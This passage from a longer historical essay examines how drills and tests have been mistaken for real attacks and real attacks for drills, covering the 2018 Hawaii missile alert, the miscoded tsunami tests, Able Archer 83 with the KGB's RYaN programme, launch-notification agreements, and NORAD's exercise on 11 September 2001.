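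- At 8:05 the midnight supervisor telephoned the watch centre and played a recording. It began with "exercise, exercise, exercise", continued with wording from a real public alert, including "this is not a drill", and closed with "exercise" three times more.
- At 8:07 an officer of the day shift chose the real missile alert from a menu that also contained the test version. The program asked whether he was sure, and he clicked "yes".
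- At 8:08 his own mobile phone sounded the alert. This was the first sign to the watch centre that the message had gone to the public.
- At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert. The cancellation stopped further transmission but did not tell anyone that the alert was false.
- At 8:20 the agency wrote on Facebook and Twitter that there was no missile threat.
- At 8:45 it sent a correction to phones and broadcasters, 38 minutes after the alert.

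#### Where the contradiction came from

Wiley said that the recording departed from the agency's standard drill procedure, which puts the blame on the supervisor who made it. Oliveira's findings suggest that the procedure was at least partly to blame. He wrote that the supervisor had recorded the notification script from the agency's checklist manual, which used "real world" and "this is not a drill" for an actual attack. He recommended removing those phrases from the practice version. If he was right, any supervisor who read the script aloud and added "exercise" at the beginning and end would have produced the same contradiction.

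The FCC's final report advised agencies to limit who could write or change a drill message and to avoid the phrase "this is not a drill" in practice runs, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018).

#### Did he press the wrong button?

Bloomberg's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018) reports that Hawaii's governor, David Ige, told reporters on the day of the alert that an employee had "pushed the wrong button". But the officer who sent the alert said in a written statement that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and so had sent the real alert on purpose. The other officers all heard "exercise" and knew that it was a drill.

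In January the FCC would not choose between the two explanations, because the officer had refused an interview. By April it had decided that he "believed that the missile threat was real", according to its final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*.

The FCC's conclusion is probably right, although the statement also gave the officer an excuse. The recording contained the words he remembered. Oliveira found that the officer, whom the agency fired, had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that colleagues had complained about his work for more than ten years. This record makes a genuine misunderstanding more likely, but it also raises the question of why he was at the console.

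The two explanations call for different remedies. If an officer means to send a test and clicks on the wrong line, a better screen can prevent the mistake. Hawaii's screen was poor because live and test alerts shared a menu and a login, and the program showed the same prompt for both, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Wiley said other agencies usually kept live alerts behind a separate login or in a separate program, and marked test screens with colours or watermarks. Oliveira wanted the prompt to name the action, as in "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert".

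But an officer who believes a missile is coming will log in to the live program, read the specific prompt and click "yes". A practice computer, which Oliveira also recommended, would not have stopped him in an unannounced drill, because he would have gone to the live console, as in an attack. A second person probably would have stopped him, since everyone else in the room knew it was a drill.

*All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018) found that the software could not require two people to approve an alert, and that only some shifts had a rule requiring it. After January, the agency adopted such a rule for all alerts and tests. The checklist also allowed a single telephone call to set off the sirens and the public alert, with no step for calling back Pacific Command, which already knew there was no missile.

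Calling back to confirm an alert takes time, and Oliveira noted the officers' sense of urgency. People in Hawaii would have only minutes to shelter, and a rule that slows every alert would leave them less time. Having a second officer already in the room check the alert would add seconds.

#### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. The agency took another 36 minutes to tell the public, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight, mainly because nobody had planned how to correct a false alert. The software had no ready-made message for a false alarm, and the checklist had no step for sending one. Staff in another branch of the agency had already seen that the checklist needed an all-clear section. Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written that section in the previous two months.

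Staff improvised instead, and at 8:09 they told the counties in one of their first messages that there was no missile threat and that "this is a drill", a confusing description of an alert that the whole state had just received. At 8:27 they discussed which category of official message would suit a correction. They then telephoned the Federal Emergency Management Agency for advice because they wrongly believed they had to. The call settled the matter in 45 seconds, but staff still had to write the correction, which went out a quarter of an hour later.

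Meanwhile, calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's lines. The governor did not repeat the denial on Twitter until 8:24 because he did not know his password. The agency's staff had access to a priority telephone service for emergencies, but none reported using it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a summary from an American public-safety communications body.

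The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. It is less firm about drills without notice, which other agencies used only in special circumstances. Wiley thought that Hawaii's unusual number of them had made an error more likely. The FCC asked agencies to consider carefully how often to run such drills and to supervise them properly, but did not ask agencies to give them up. That seems reasonable, since a crew that always knows when a drill is coming never practises responding to a surprise.

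### A tsunami test that computers took for a warning

In Hawaii, the officer acted on only one of the recording's two labels, and a similar error occurred in software less than a month later. At about 8:30 a.m. on 6 February 2018, the US National Weather Service issued its routine monthly test of tsunami messages. AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, automatically sent the test as a real warning to phones along the East Coast and the Gulf of Mexico and in the Caribbean.

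A person reading the message would have seen the word "TEST" in its header, but computers read a line of code instead. The Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 18-94* (Allen, 2018) gives a later example that begins "/T.NEW.PAAQ.TS.W.9013". The first letter is T for a test and O for an operational message. "TS.W" means a tsunami warning, and the four digits are the event's tracking number. Apart from the tracking number, a test and a real warning may differ in this line by one letter, much as NORAD's line check differed from an attack report by one digit in 1980.

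AccuWeather and the Weather Service blamed each other. AccuWeather told NPR (2018) that the codes "used coding for real warning" despite the word "test" in the header. The Weather Service insisted it had coded the message as a test, and Newsday (2018) reports that a *Washington Post* meteorologist checked the alerts and found the T for "test" on all of them. That evening AccuWeather (2018) changed its position, saying one part of the code indicated a real warning and another a possible test.

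The findings of Daryl Herzmann, who runs an archive of Weather Service data at Iowa State University, fit the second version better. He told WHYY (*False alarms highlight weaknesses in national alert system*, 2018) that the message correctly carried the T flag but reused the tracking number of an earlier, real tsunami warning, and that AccuWeather's computers had probably given the number priority over the flag. AccuWeather said that The Weather Channel and some television stations had also shown a warning, so the weakness may not have been limited to AccuWeather's software.

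AccuWeather defended its system's rule of treating a message as real when the codes conflicted. People may have only minutes to escape a tsunami, so the rule was meant "to save lives". That is defensible when the response is to walk uphill, but it would be a bad rule when the response is to launch missiles, because an unnecessary evacuation can be reversed and a launch can't. The right default for an unclear label depends on what the recipient will do with the message, and a sender with many recipients may not know that. The Weather Service, for example, said that hundreds of companies redistributed its messages.

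In May 2018, a simpler failure led the Emergency Alert System in Alaska to broadcast another tsunami test as a real warning. Herzmann explains in AccuWeather's *Miscoded test Tsunami Warning wrongly distributed in Alaska and causes public concern* (2018) that the Weather Service sent the message twice. The first copy broke off about halfway through, before the line with the T that marked it as a test. The second was complete, and computers correctly treated it as a test.

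The Weather Service blamed an outside company for decoding the message improperly. But a post that Czarnecki (2018) forwarded to a mailing list for emergency broadcasters, in *False tsunami alarm*, says that the Weather Service itself had cut the message short, and regularly did so. Both accounts could be true if the Weather Service sent the message without its label and the company's program treated a message with no test flag as a real warning.

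AccuWeather had written to the Weather Service about this problem more than three years earlier, after a similar false alarm on the West Coast in October 2014. Its chief executive, Barry Myers, warned that many companies' programs relied on the word in the header and the test flag, and that these had proved unreliable. Events supported his warning, although he had his own reasons to criticise the Weather Service, whose free services competed with his company. By 2018 he was President Trump's nominee to head the agency that oversees the Weather Service.

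The Weather Service changed its format on 1 April 2019. Test messages now have their own series of tracking numbers, starting with 9, so a test can no longer share a number with a real warning. It also moved the line of code close to the top of the message, so a message that breaks off halfway would still include it. The first change deals with what Herzmann found in February, and the second with what happened in May. Neither change helps if a company's program ignores the code.

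A false alert also changes how people treat the next one. A man in Connecticut who received the February warning told reporters that he would now have to ask each time, "Is it a test?", and might lose time if the danger was real.

### False alerts without a known drill

Officials attributed false missile alerts in the United Arab Emirates in June 2026 and Israel in July 2026 to technical faults. A technical fault can involve test data, as it did at NORAD in November 1979. But without evidence that a test set off either alert, they are more like the false alarm caused by a failed chip in June 1980 than the one in Hawaii.

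## When has a foreign exercise been taken for an attack?

A foreign exercise can cause alarm even when every report of it is accurate. In November 1983, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland prepared to use nuclear weapons while NATO rehearsed nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow mistook the exercise for the start of an attack.

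### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which headquarters staff sent each other the messages they would send in a war but moved few troops. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of troop manoeuvres. According to *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe for one of these manoeuvres, Reforger 83.

The staff were practising how to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons and how to pass on the answer. The National Security Archive (2016) published NATO's script, in which a bloc called Orange stood for the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. Orange invaded West Germany by 4 November and used chemical weapons two days later. On the morning of 8 November, NATO's commanders asked to fire a few nuclear weapons at fixed targets the next day. Orange kept advancing, so they asked to fire more. On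 11 November the imaginary war became a full-scale nuclear one, and the exercise ended.

The 1983 exercise would have sounded unusual to anyone listening in. *The Soviet “War Scare”* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, lists several changes from earlier years. The imaginary forces had previously started at General Alert, but in 1983 messages sent before the exercise moved them there in stages from normal readiness. Headquarters also sent more messages to the units below them, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. A British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, adds that NATO had substantially changed its message formats for the move from conventional to nuclear war. A Soviet listener would have heard forces move from peace to nuclear war in unfamiliar messages, as they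 might have in a real attack.

According to Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the US National Security Council told several senior figures to stay out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal. President Reagan, Vice President Bush, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO's supreme commander took no part. The signal could work only if Soviet intelligence knew they were absent.

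### What Soviet forces did

Soviet forces usually responded to Able Archer by collecting more intelligence and raising readiness at a few garrisons. In 1983, the Board found a reaction "unparalleled in scale":

- Air units stopped flying from 4 to 10 November, except for intelligence flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
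- Some units went to 30-minute readiness around the clock and received priority targets.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years.

The Board says that Soviet officers expected the exercise at some point between 3 and 11 November, so it could still have been the reason the flying stopped three days before it began. Western writers have confused the dates as well. The Board gives 7 to 11 November, but the British report gives 2 to 11 November. A historian gave the same dates as the British report, and a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force after-action report to correct them.

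Soviet commanders had reasons to be nervous that autumn. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. It said their range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists put it at 2,500. By Soviet estimates, the missiles would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow from about 30 minutes to about eight. Soviet war plans also assumed that NATO would use a large training manoeuvre as cover for an attack, as the Soviet Union had done in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

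### Perroots keeps the alert level where it was

Leonard Perroots, the general who headed intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, learned of part of the Soviet alert while it was happening. One report concerned a squadron of fighter-bombers at Neuruppin in East Germany. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, American analysts concluded that the squadron was loading a set of weapons it had never loaded before, which they took to be a wartime load. General Billy Minter, who commanded the air forces, asked Perroots whether the United States should react. Perroots said there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture", and Minter's forces did not raise their alert.

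According to Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021), Perroots learned only after the exercise that every unit of the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had gone on high alert, with preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. When he retired in January 1989, he wrote that if he had known this at the time, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

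Perroots may therefore have made the right decision partly because he was badly informed. If he had known everything, he would have had a stronger case for arming American aircraft. Had he done so, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations during an exercise, which was what they feared. The Board praised the officers in charge but thought they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

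In February 2021, the State Department published Perroots's memorandum in an official history, along with a reply from two senior CIA officials. They called the Soviet alert "a worrisome episode" and admitted that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". In 2025, the department removed these records from the online volume after the CIA won a court case over the original memorandum. The National Security Archive then republished them.

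### RYaN

By 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had been looking for signs of a surprise attack for two years. It called the programme RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Its aim, as Yuri Andropov put it in a secret speech in March 1981, was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". Andropov then headed the KGB, and he became Soviet leader in November 1982. The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech and an account of the directive that KGB stations abroad received in February 1983.

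The directive set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Moscow thought NATO would probably prepare an attack "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc." and would need seven to ten days between the decision and the strike. An officer following these instructions would have had to treat a large exercise as a possible sign of attack, and a more realistic one as a stronger sign.

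The programme also had a computer model, which, by the Board's account, the KGB put into service in 1979 to measure the balance of power between the two sides. The model's database held 40,000 weighted items, covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and natural resources. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

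The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power as a percentage of it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 but preferred 70, to leave a margin. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of that point, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to military plans.

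The designers assumed that the United States might attack once it had a decisive lead. The score could therefore show a dangerous imbalance developing over several years, but not whether the aircraft on a particular runway were carrying real warheads. Judging that depended on the reports from abroad, some of which also went into the database.

#### How the reports became biased

The Board's examples come mainly from the KGB station in London in early 1984. None of the officers there who worked on RYaN believed an attack was close, but Moscow wanted signs of one, so they sent whatever matched the list. In March they sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. They had found the story in a British newspaper. They also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on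 the list, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

The reports that reached Moscow left out the officers' doubts and usually did not name their sources. Analysts there could not tell whether information was secret or came from a newspaper, or whether an officer believed the warning sign he reported or had sent it to satisfy his superiors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sign appears in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks. It is nine times as likely before an attack, so seeing it should multiply the odds of an attack by nine. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, three independent signs of this kind raise them to 729 to 1,000, a probability of about 42 per cent. Now suppose that officers under pressure report the sign in 96 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 80 per cent of ordinary weeks. Each report should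 then multiply the odds by only 1.2, and three of them leave the probability below 0.2 per cent. An analyst or a program that still multiplied the odds by nine for each report would put the probability at about 42 per cent.

More reports would not have corrected the error. If Moscow sends ten stations the same list and praises those that find matches, their reports don't corroborate one another, because all ten are following the same instruction. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious.

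#### Was the computer working in 1983?

Miles argues that RYaN could not have raised an alarm during Able Archer, because it was still a research project. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and its officers were arguing about which signs to include. They did not settle on the final list of 292 until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought the programme a "burdensome waste of time".

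The Board dates the working model to 1979, which seems to contradict this. The two accounts may describe different parts of the programme, since a model of the balance of power could have been running before the system for weighing signs of attack was. Miles relies on East German and Czechoslovak files from the time, while the Board relied on intelligence sources and did not know what most of the data items were. Miles's evidence makes it very unlikely that a computer warned Moscow of an attack in November 1983.

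The reports were already biased by 1983, before any program had weighed them. In the same talks, Kryuchkov said some KGB officers abroad already had to report every two weeks. RYaN was an early attempt to automate strategic warning, and its designers fed it reports of foreign exercises.

### How afraid were Soviet leaders?

The story of a near-war first came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He said Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and he concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. The Board also describes a telegram from one of those dates, which told stations in Western Europe to report on the alert at American bases and look for signs of a nuclear attack.

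No copy of the telegram has turned up, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not remember it. According to Miles, the historian Mark Kramer thinks that KGB sources passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them. Even if the telegram was as Gordievsky described it, it would show only what KGB headquarters wanted to know. The military decided whether to arm aircraft, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior officer of the General Staff, said that the staff would not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy. Jones reports that a Czechoslovak intelligence officer partly confirmed Gordievsky's account, supporting his description of the mood but not of the telegram, by saying that his KGB colleagues were obsessed with the German surprise attack of 1941.

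The American intelligence records are better evidence of what Soviet forces did, since they draw on intercepted signals from the time, but much weaker evidence of why they did it. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* points out that the Board had no access to Soviet archives and did not interview Soviet officials. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Miles made a similar objection to the 2021 release, noting that the near-miss accounts focus on one passage, which gives the opinion of Perroots's own analysts.

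#### What the Eastern archives add

Miles, Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, another historian who has worked in Eastern archives, all reject the story that Able Archer nearly led to war. The documents Miles cites show that the Warsaw Pact knew a great deal about the exercise. East German officers had most of the script in advance and wrote that its nuclear phase served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO's headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. A Soviet general recalled that his side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and expected to recognise a real order.

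These papers show that reassuring information was available within the Warsaw Pact. They cannot show whether Soviet commanders believed it, because most KGB and General Staff records are still closed.

The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and talked mostly about domestic matters, and its records contain nothing about the exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a member, said the exercise never came before the Politburo. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov, who was seriously ill, governed from his hospital bed, so the important talks would not appear in the minutes. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo held an emergency meeting without him after the Korean airliner was shot down. Miles's argument is more convincing, because it is hard to believe that Soviet leaders expected a nuclear attack and left no trace of it in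 the minutes, their memoirs or the memories of the people around them.

#### The same witnesses on both sides

Some of the dispute depends on how much is quoted from Viktor Yesin, who was a staff officer for the Soviet medium-range nuclear missiles in 1983. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. In the interview published by the National Security Archive, Yesin adds that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. He also says that his missile forces went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours, and that the chief of the General Staff was in a protected command post at its climax.

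In July 1981, Andropov told the head of East German state security that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles cites this as evidence that Andropov did not expect an attack, but in the Archive's version of the conversation, Andropov continues, "Maybe I am wrong."

Several Soviet officials later said they had never heard of Able Archer, but they may still have known of the exercise, because most of them knew the whole series as Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer but called Autumn Forge and Reforger the most dangerous of NATO's exercises. He also said he had felt no immediate threat of war.

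The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* on 19 November that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from a real deployment for attack. He was writing for the public while Moscow was campaigning against the new American missiles, so this may have been propaganda. Three months later the point was repeated in a confidential military journal, which was less likely to be written to impress foreigners, but the article opened with Ustinov's words and attributed the rest to Western observers.

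#### Fear or a show of force?

Miles reads the alert as an ordinary reply to a large NATO exercise, meant to remind Washington that Soviet forces were ready. Missile officers heard at the time that they were on higher alert because of the national holiday on 7 November. But the Board notes that Soviet commanders ordered many of the steps in secret. A show of force only works if the other side sees it, so the secrecy suggests that the commanders wanted to be ready without provoking NATO. This argument is good but not decisive, because Soviet officers knew that the Americans were listening and may have expected them to notice.

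The date the alert ended matters more. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as NATO's script reached its first use of nuclear weapons. If so, Soviet commanders relaxed just when a disguised attack would have been most likely, and they cannot have been very afraid of one. The Board says air units were grounded until 10 November and the alert was withdrawn by the 11th, the day the exercise finished. If those dates are right, the alert lasted as long as the danger would have. Soviet air force records could settle which dates are correct, but no historian has produced them.

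The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Archive concedes that there is "no evidence of an 'imminent' Soviet launch", and Miles accepts that some units raised their alert. The evidence best fits a Soviet military that thought it was watching an exercise but was not quite sure, so it prepared part of its air force in case it was wrong. That was still dangerous, because an American officer could have responded by raising the alert on his own side.

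American analysts were much more certain in 1984. In two formal estimates that year, they wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent war. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the first estimate, still thought years later that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". The Board wanted analysts to give each explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm that would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it, rather than adopt the opposite certainty. Soviet fear could then justify caution even if it was not the most likely explanation, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to nuclear war, while taking it seriously might only mean changing how NATO ran an exercise.

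### Real missiles fired in training

Nobody launched a missile during Able Archer. When a country does fire missiles in training, the other side's sensors correctly report a launch, but for the first few minutes they may not show where the missile is going.

A Soviet exercise was taken for an attack on 15 March 1980 (the evening of 14 March in Washington), when submarine missiles were fired near the Kuril Islands. Until a missile's motor burns out, its final speed is unknown, so computers can predict only a fan-shaped area where it might land. Odom (1980) writes in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that launches from that area were not unusual, but that the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

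SAC changed the readiness of its forces at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later, NORAD and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. The conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had flown long enough for officers to see that they were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom thought the conference might have been avoidable, but what he heard on the call persuaded him that it had been prudent. If officers had had to decide in the first two minutes, the data would have been correct but would not have ruled out an attack on North America.

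A similar alarm reached the public in Germany 40 years later, on 12 December 2020, when loudspeakers at Ramstein, a large American air base, told people to take cover. The base later said that its command post had received an alert about a real missile launch in the European theatre. Within minutes, staff learned that the launch was part of a training exercise and posed no threat to the area, and they told people so. The base did not say whose missile it was. That day, the Russian submarine *Vladimir Monomakh* fired four Bulava missiles from the Sea of Okhotsk, in the Pacific, to a test range in north-western Russia. Press reports made a likely but unconfirmed link between the two events.

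Ramstein's staff corrected the alarm much faster than Hawaii's emergency agency did in 2018. But Russia normally gives the United States at least a day's notice of such launches. If it did so that week, either the notice did not reach the command post or the staff could not match it to the alert in time.

### Does advance notice prevent this?

The clearest example of a notice that failed is the launch of a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket, on 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar detected it. Its speed and position meant it could have been a Trident missile from an American submarine, and Russian officers had long worried that an attack might begin with a single missile exploding high above them to blind their radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides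 opened the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. After some minutes, the officers saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the ministry that received the letter never passed it on to the radar crews. This ordinary administrative failure is less doubtful than the rest of the story, much of which rests on Yeltsin's announcement the day after the launch that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have wanted to look in command. No one has shown that Russian forces came close to launching.

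#### What the agreements cover

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to exchange some notices long before this. Under the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each side must announce planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory toward the other. It must also tell the other at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A protocol of September 1976, in force from March 1977, dealt with urgent nuclear messages. According to the National Security Archive, the protocol seems to have been secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013.

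Neither would have helped much in the cases above. The missiles launched in March 1980 landed on Soviet territory, so the 1971 agreement does not seem to have required notice. Able Archer involved no launches. European governments had also agreed in 1975 to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, but command post exercises involve few troops.

In May 1988 the two countries closed the first of these gaps. Each must now give the other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it will land, so a launch like that of March 1980 would now require notice. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and remains valid for four days. The countries exchange these notices through special communications centres in their capitals.

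The 1989 agreement requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year that includes heavy bombers. This leaves out most of what made Able Archer alarming. Neither agreement would require NATO to tell Moscow if it held the same exercise today, with new message formats, a simulated rise through the alert levels and dummy warheads. According to the National Security Archive, a memorandum circulated among the CIA's leaders in March 1984 showed that some American officials thought it wise to warn the Soviet Union of future nuclear exercises. NATO now voluntarily announces its yearly nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon.

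The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to many more countries. Its more than 140 members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The code is a political commitment, not a treaty, and China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan have not joined. It would cover many rockets outside the agreements between Washington and Moscow, but it cannot ensure that a foreign ministry passes a notice on to radar operators.

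#### What still operates in late 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. The older, separate agreements on notices did not expire with it.

| Agreement | What a party announces | Position after New START |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 risk agreement | Launches towards the other side; unidentified objects that could create a risk of war | No end date |
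| 1976 protocol | Urgent nuclear messages | Present use unclear |
| 1988 launch agreement | Every long-range or submarine missile launch, 24 hours ahead | Separate from New START; both sides said in 2023 that they would continue |
| 1989 exercise agreement | One major bomber exercise a year, 14 days ahead | Separate from New START; the United States said in 2023 that it would continue |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Ballistic missile and space launches | Voluntary, and separate from New START |

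Outsiders cannot confirm that every notice promised in 2023 still arrives, because the two governments do not normally publish them. A notice becomes known only when an official mentions it. In November 2024, for example, American officials said that Russia had warned them through the nuclear risk channel shortly before it fired a new type of ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow described the missile as intermediate-range, which would put it outside the 1988 agreement. Moscow sent the warning anyway, presumably so that American officers would not mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

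The end of New START did take away other information. Under the treaty, the United States and Russia told each other when they moved missiles and bombers between bases, and they inspected each other's forces. Both practices had stopped before the treaty expired. An officer who sees bombers being loaded during an exercise now has less background information to judge whether this is normal.

The other side also has to believe a notice, since a government planning to attack under cover of an exercise could send one too. Warning officers therefore still have to compare the notice with what their sensors report. In June 2000, presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches as they happened. The centre, which would have let each side check its own data against the other's, never opened.

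## When has a real attack been taken for a drill?

Officers may doubt a true report of an attack because their own side is running a drill and the report could be part of it. American air defence staff took seconds to rule out a drill on 11 September 2001. An attacker can also create doubt by preparing in full view and calling the preparations an exercise. In October 1973 Israel and the CIA dismissed Egypt's preparations as an exercise until hours before the attack.

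### The hijack call of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the Northeast Air Defense Sector, a NORAD command post at Rome in New York State, was several days into Vigilant Guardian, an exercise simulating a Russian bomber attack. At 8:37:52, Joseph Cooper of the civilian air traffic centre near Boston telephoned to say that a hijacked airliner was heading for New York and that he needed fighters. Jeremy Powell, the sergeant who took the call, asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" Cooper answered, "No, this is not an exercise, not a test." The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, published the exchange from the recording.

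Powell had good reason to ask, because a simulated hijacking could have begun with the same kind of call. During Vigilant Guardian, controllers in a simulation cell played outside bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Miles Kara's *Exercise Vigilant Guardian, in perspective*, which draws on the sector's tapes. The sector had rehearsed a hijacking involving a Cuban airliner the day before the real call. The Air Force historian Priscilla Jones writes in *The First 109 Minutes* (2011) that the sector was practising for hijackings every week in 1993, when it last helped with a real one. If it kept up that pace, its staff had handled more than 400 simulated hijackings since then.

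Kara found on the tapes that the sector's staff called themselves "Absence" in exercise play and "Huntress" otherwise. But Cooper used neither name when he opened the call, so Powell had to ask whether it was part of the exercise. He could ask because he was talking to a person, whereas the officer in Hawaii in 2018 was listening to a recording.

The sector's morning then went as follows:

- **8:46:** The sector ordered two fighters at Otis, a base on Cape Cod, to take off. In the same minute the airliner, American 11, hit the World Trade Center.
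- **8:53:** The fighters were in the air.
- **9:03:** A second airliner, United 175, hit the World Trade Center.
- **9:30:** Simulated radar tracks for the day's exercise began to feed into the sector's screens.
- **10:11:** NORAD told the sector to end all exercise inputs. All four hijacked aircraft had crashed by then.

The simulated radar feed at 9:30 could have done more harm than the question on the telephone. Trackers were searching for American 11 because the FAA had wrongly reported that it was still flying towards Washington. The hijackers had switched off its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, so the trackers were looking for an unnamed dot among thousands. Someone ordered the crew to "turn the sim switches off", and they did so in less than ten seconds. Kara thinks the speaker was Major Kevin Nasypany, who was in charge of the floor. The speaker recognised the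 drill data at once, so it was not a leak, but nobody had stopped the feed when the real attack began almost an hour earlier.

### Did the exercise slow the response?

The 9/11 Commission concluded, in a note to its report, that the exercise had "if anything, expedited" the response because more staff were on duty. It cited an interview with Colonel Robert Marr, who commanded the sector, and quoted testimony from General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD, that his people needed about 30 seconds to adjust to the real attack. Both men were answering for the performance of their own commands.

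At the 9/11 Commission's hearing in June 2004, Eberhart also credited the exercise with getting the fighters up in six or eight minutes, when the rules allowed 15. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had commanded NORAD before Eberhart, told the Commission that the response would have been "very similar" without the exercise, since some crews are always on duty. Myers is more convincing about the fighters, because the two jets at Otis stood on alert around the clock, and extra staff in a command post do not obviously explain why their pilots were quick.

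The 30-second figure is harder to check. One commissioner said it matched the recordings but asked whether there had been more confusion later, and Eberhart said there had not. Jones found that Powell's colleagues and superiors repeated his question several times and at first wondered whether planners were inserting the details they heard. Even after the second impact, staff kept telling one another that the events were real. In a chat log released by the National Archives, an air defence officer typed "REAL WORLD" on a request to load missiles. Labelling real messages this way makes real messages without the label easier to doubt.

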